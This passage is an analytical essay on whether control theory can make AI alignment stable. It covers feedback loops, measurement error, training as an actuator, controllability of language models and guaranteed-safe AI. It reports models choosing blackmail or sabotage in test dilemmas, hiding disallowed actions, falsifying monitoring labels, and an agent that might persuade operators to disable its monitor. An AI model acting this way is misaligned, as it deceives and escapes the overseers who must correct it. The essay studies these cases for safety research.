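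Current models may be a favourable starting point. Millidge thinks some of them, such as Claude, may already be close enough to the target. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also considers most current language models fairly well aligned, but remains very worried about future ones.

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to government policy. Each layer would have its own controller and give the layer above a guarantee, such as a limit on how much it amplifies disturbances, much as in the small-gain argument.

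A toy model shows how two layers could fit together:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

Here w is a network's weights, u is the training update and ξ is the randomness of training. The safety score y depends on the weights through known coefficients c, with measurement noise v. Perrier applies an LQG regulator, which estimates the weights from the score and chooses updates that minimize a quadratic objective.

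The model fails with two weights that have independent noise. If c = (1, 0), the score depends only on the first weight. The second drifts at random, and no update rule based on the score can stop it. With noise of 0.01 per step, the second weight is typically about 1 away from its starting value after 10,000 steps, while the score stays on target. The equation for the regulator's steady estimator has no solution in this case. Adding more weights doesn't help, because a single score measures only one direction in the space of weights.

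Developers can read every weight directly, which removes this difficulty but leaves another. Perrier's control law, as printed, pushes the weights toward zero. To push them toward the weights of a well-aligned model instead, the designer would already need to know those weights and could then load them directly.

### A target and a distance from it

One commenter on Millidge's post makes a similar objection. The commenter argues that control theory is for plants that engineers can influence only through limited actuators, whereas developers can change any weight in a network. If developers also had a precise target and a reliable way to measure how far a model is from it, they could follow an ordinary gradient and would not need control theory. The commenter is right that developers lack both, but the conclusion goes slightly too far, since repeatedly measuring an error and reducing it is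 feedback, and a model that keeps learning would need correcting again.

Millidge agrees that developers must define the target and the deviation mathematically. The distance between two sets of weights cannot serve as a Lyapunov function, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

In practice, developers use failure rates on tests. If a model passes all of 1,000 test scenarios, its true failure rate in scenarios of that kind is below 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. An agent that meets a million such situations could still fail about 3,000 times, and the calculation doesn't cover other kinds of situations. When a model passes every test, the results also give the controller no further errors to correct.

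People may also change their minds about the target. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that people must be able to keep resetting those goals. The tracking proof for the reactor allows this because it holds for any bounded command. But an agent whose advice changes what people ask for is in effect choosing its own target, like the learner that could adjust its own reference model.

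### Measurements that the agent can affect

According to Millidge, developers can in theory observe almost everything about an AI system, because they control its hardware and can inspect its weights, activations and code. Using that access to measure alignment would probably require significant advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

Feedback cannot correct errors in the measurement it relies on. If the reactor's thermometer reads 10 degrees too low, a PI controller brings the reading to the target and holds the reactor 10 degrees too hot. The alignment version is Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. Perrier replies that the law affects every method that optimizes something, and that robust control can allow for the worst case. An engineer who knows that the thermometer is off by at most 10 degrees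 can aim 10 degrees lower, but nobody knows a comparable limit on the gap between a safety benchmark and an agent's behaviour in the world.

Some measurements are also getting worse, because developers who check on a model by reading its reasoning now see less of what produces its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activations.

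A more serious problem for a proof is that measurement error can depend on the agent. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies of misbehaviour by frontier models from several developers, including one in which models falsified labels used for monitoring AI. Averaging many readings reduces random noise, but not errors that depend on the agent. If a thermometer reads correctly up to 5 degrees and shows zero above that, a controller that relies on it stops cooling the reactor above 5 degrees, when cooling is most needed.

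Another commenter thinks that Millidge has misunderstood the pessimists. According to this commenter, they fear that an early AI already has the wrong goals and cooperates only because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting, not that a small initial error will grow. The commenter does not share that fear, but such an AI would resemble the reactor whose side reaction starts only above 2 degrees and stays hidden until then.

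### Training as an actuator

Millidge lists several possible actuators, including further training, editing a model's weights and adding signals to its activations. These can be imprecise, as long as applying one more strongly moves the model further in the intended direction. Together they must cover every direction in which values can drift, which is the alignment counterpart of the Kalman rank test.

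In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how well training does this. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. It chose the harmful action in 22 per cent of cases on average. They then trained copies of the model on different data.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Harmful choices |
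|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the harmful action avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answer | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model the right action in almost the same situation, the most obvious correction, did relatively little. The advice data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Much of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer in that data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the model made harmful choices 19 per cent of the time.

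Training on dilemmas like those in the test also lowered the test score, where lower is better, without improving the model's results in separate audits of its behaviour. In control terms, this input changed the measured variable but barely changed the others. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because a low score then no longer indicates good behaviour elsewhere. The model trained on advice did better on the audits too.

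The direction of an input's effect can also be surprising. A model behaves worse while it is under an instruction to stop at nothing. But when Kutasov and colleagues put the same instruction before well-behaved answers during training, the trained model behaved better than it did when they used milder instructions. Adaptive control can handle an effect whose sign is unknown, but the controller may first push hard in the wrong direction while it searches for the sign, as Nussbaum's did.

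In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, but this was a mild test because the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, and they cannot fully explain why some of the methods work.

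Lindsey is less encouraging overall, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Some training data have broad effects, but developers find out which by experiment, whereas proving stability requires knowing at least roughly what effect an input will have.

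*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to a complete loop. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on correcting one failure, such as deception or flattery, in a target model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, measured the result on safety benchmarks and tried again.

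Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods significantly reduced the problem and largely preserved the model's general ability. They also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

This is evidence for Millidge's view that a measure-and-correct loop can work without a detailed theory of the plant. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so the experiment did not test the hardest of the requirements. Anthropic also notes that the evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

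### Delays and sudden changes

Correction has to arrive in time. Suppose a model's deviation from its target grows by a factor a with each round of self-improvement, and developers respond in proportion to a measurement that is d rounds old:

x(t+1) = a x(t) − k x(t−d)

A value of k that stabilizes this loop exists only if a is below 1 + 1/d. If deviations grow by 20 per cent per round, the measurement can be up to four rounds old. If they double, even a delay of one round is too long. A controller that keeps track of corrections already on their way can tolerate longer delays, but only if it knows a accurately.

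Millidge points out that developers, unlike reactor engineers, can pause the system after each round for as long as their tests take. They can also discard a faulty version and return to the previous one, which is a more powerful control action than almost any in the stability proofs. Both options depend on detecting the fault before the new version does harm, and some faults may appear only after months of use.

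Some changes may be too abrupt for gradual correction. A new version of an AI system can be a different network trained from scratch, so its values need not be close to its predecessor's. In the cubic plant from the section on certificates, for example, the law u = −x corrects any deviation below 1 but cannot correct a single jump to 1.1. A developer would need to know that no round of improvement can cause a jump too large to correct.

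That is a question about how training changes a model, and one commenter objects that nobody knows the relevant "physics" of self-improvement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) begins to address this. It introduces a formal framework that describes quantitatively which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training setups. A framework like this could eventually give control theorists equations to start from, but only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

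Another commenter considers the whole outline reasonable and objects only to the schedule. They see the outline as a list of very hard problems that people have been pointing out for over 15 years. They say none is close to a solution, although leading laboratories expect recursive self-improvement within one to three years.

### Is a language model controllable?

Control theorists would ask what the inputs can make a system do before designing any feedback. In 2023, Soatto and colleagues studied whether a user could steer a language model to any chosen meaning, and Bhargava and colleagues studied which next words a short prompt could make a model produce. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, argue that earlier theory of this kind often relies on impractical assumptions, and they provide a method that treats the model as a black box.

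In their setup, the state is the text of a conversation, the inputs are the user's messages, and a fixed function assigns each reply a value, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1. A value is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of messages produces it at turn t. A set of values is controllable if every value in it is reachable from every opening. Unlike the classical definition, this one concerns only a measured property of the output, not the whole state.

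Nobody can try every message, so the method samples them at random. For a property like formality, it also divides the scale into N intervals. To find, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval that random messages reach with probability p or more, it is enough to sample m conversations, where

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The formula follows because m samples all miss a given interval of this kind with probability at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of the N intervals is at most N(1 − p)^m. With ten intervals and p = 0.01, 917 samples are enough to keep this bound below δ = 0.001. The result holds for any network because the calculation doesn't depend on the model.

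To estimate the controllable set, the method repeats this for k randomly chosen openings and keeps only the intervals that all of them reach. If more than a fraction α of openings cannot reach an interval, the method will probably exclude it. For α = 0.1 and error settings of 5 per cent, Cheng and colleagues' formula gives k = 57, or about 52,000 conversations in total, with an overall confidence of about 90 per cent.

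Contrary to the paper's claim, the procedure can leave out a value that belongs to the set. Suppose 90 per cent of openings can reach some level of formality and the rest cannot. That level belongs to the set for α = 0.1, but the chance that 57 random openings can all reach it is about 1 in 400. A verdict of "not controllable" may therefore reflect a few unusual openings.

They tested three small language models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, by asking for a story of a given formality. After each reply, the model automatically received feedback on whether the story was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and actual scores. Without examples in the first request, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range of formality by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

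In many conversations, the model overshot the requested value and did not settle on it. When told that its story was too formal, for example, it would often write one that was too informal. A value can therefore be reachable even though this feedback does not keep the model there, as with the two-vessel reactor.

Results varied greatly with the task. Gemma3-4B almost perfectly followed requests for odd or even numbers and for strings of a given length. Among image generators asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best had a typical error of 3.5 objects, and control over an object's position was worse. Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable range grew with size, but without examples the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers. These figures come from small models and simple prompts, and the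 trend with size suggests that frontier models would do better.

Cheng and colleagues state that a guarantee holds only for the chosen messages, openings and measure. This matters most for safety, where the aim is to show that a harmful region is unreachable. Even with just two regions, safe and unsafe, it takes about 3.7 million samples to rule out a failure that random messages cause once in a million conversations. A person or another AI searching for such a message does not choose at random, so the estimate would not apply to them. An agent in an open environment also reads web pages and emails that its developers did not write, so making it more controllable through text can also give strangers more control over it.

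### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods that start from the desired guarantee. These methods require three components: a formal specification of what counts as safe, a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and a verifier that shows that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee should be quantitative, such as an upper bound on the probability of a certain harm. A procedure that converges to this bound at a known rate could also qualify as a verifier, even without a formal proof.

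A certificate for a learned controller has the same structure, with the plant's equations as the world model, and it too is only as good as the bound on the model's error. Suppose a verifier proves that a run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm in the model, but the model's probability for any event may be wrong by up to 0.0001 at each step. The upper bound on the real chance of harm is then about 1 per cent for 100 steps and 63 per cent for 10,000 steps, and almost all of it comes from the model's error.

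A world model can avoid some of this by allowing many more outcomes than can really happen, as long as it includes the ones that do. Robust control and the energy limit for a sealed vessel both work this way. But in an open environment, a model broad enough to include every reaction by people, markets and other machines might also include disasters after almost any action, so the verifier would not approve any of them.

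In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson argues that verification relies on deduction from complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with complete rules, it would be hard to give software sufficiently accurate models and data about the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone would still have to show that the world model used for verification matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work on specific threats directly.

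*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, treats these as the two most substantive published criticisms of it. Supporters have good reason to want more than testing, because ordinary engineering standards assume an environment that is not trying to cause failures, whereas a capable AI could search for the one weakness that the tests missed. A proof covers every attack by a specified class of adversaries, but that class is also part of the model, so attacks outside it remain possible.

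The guaranteed safe AI programme is funded but far from covering general agents. Longterm Wiki's *Provable / Guaranteed Safe AI*, updated in January 2026, reports that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is investing £59 million through 2028. The page puts the limit of current verification at networks of around a million parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Better proof tools, including AI systems that write proofs, could raise that limit, but they would not show how far a world model differs from the real world.

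Perrier suggests that stochastic control could complement this work by aiming for guarantees that hold with high probability instead of certainty. Such guarantees still require a model of the randomness.

Designers can guarantee more by restricting what an agent can do. Suppose a language-model agent may only propose new gains for the reactor, and a monitor like Ng and Kim's checks each proposal against the set of possible plants. The state then stays bounded even if the agent's values are bad. If the same agent can also send messages to the plant's operators, it might persuade them to switch off the monitor. The world model would have to include the operators to cover that possibility.
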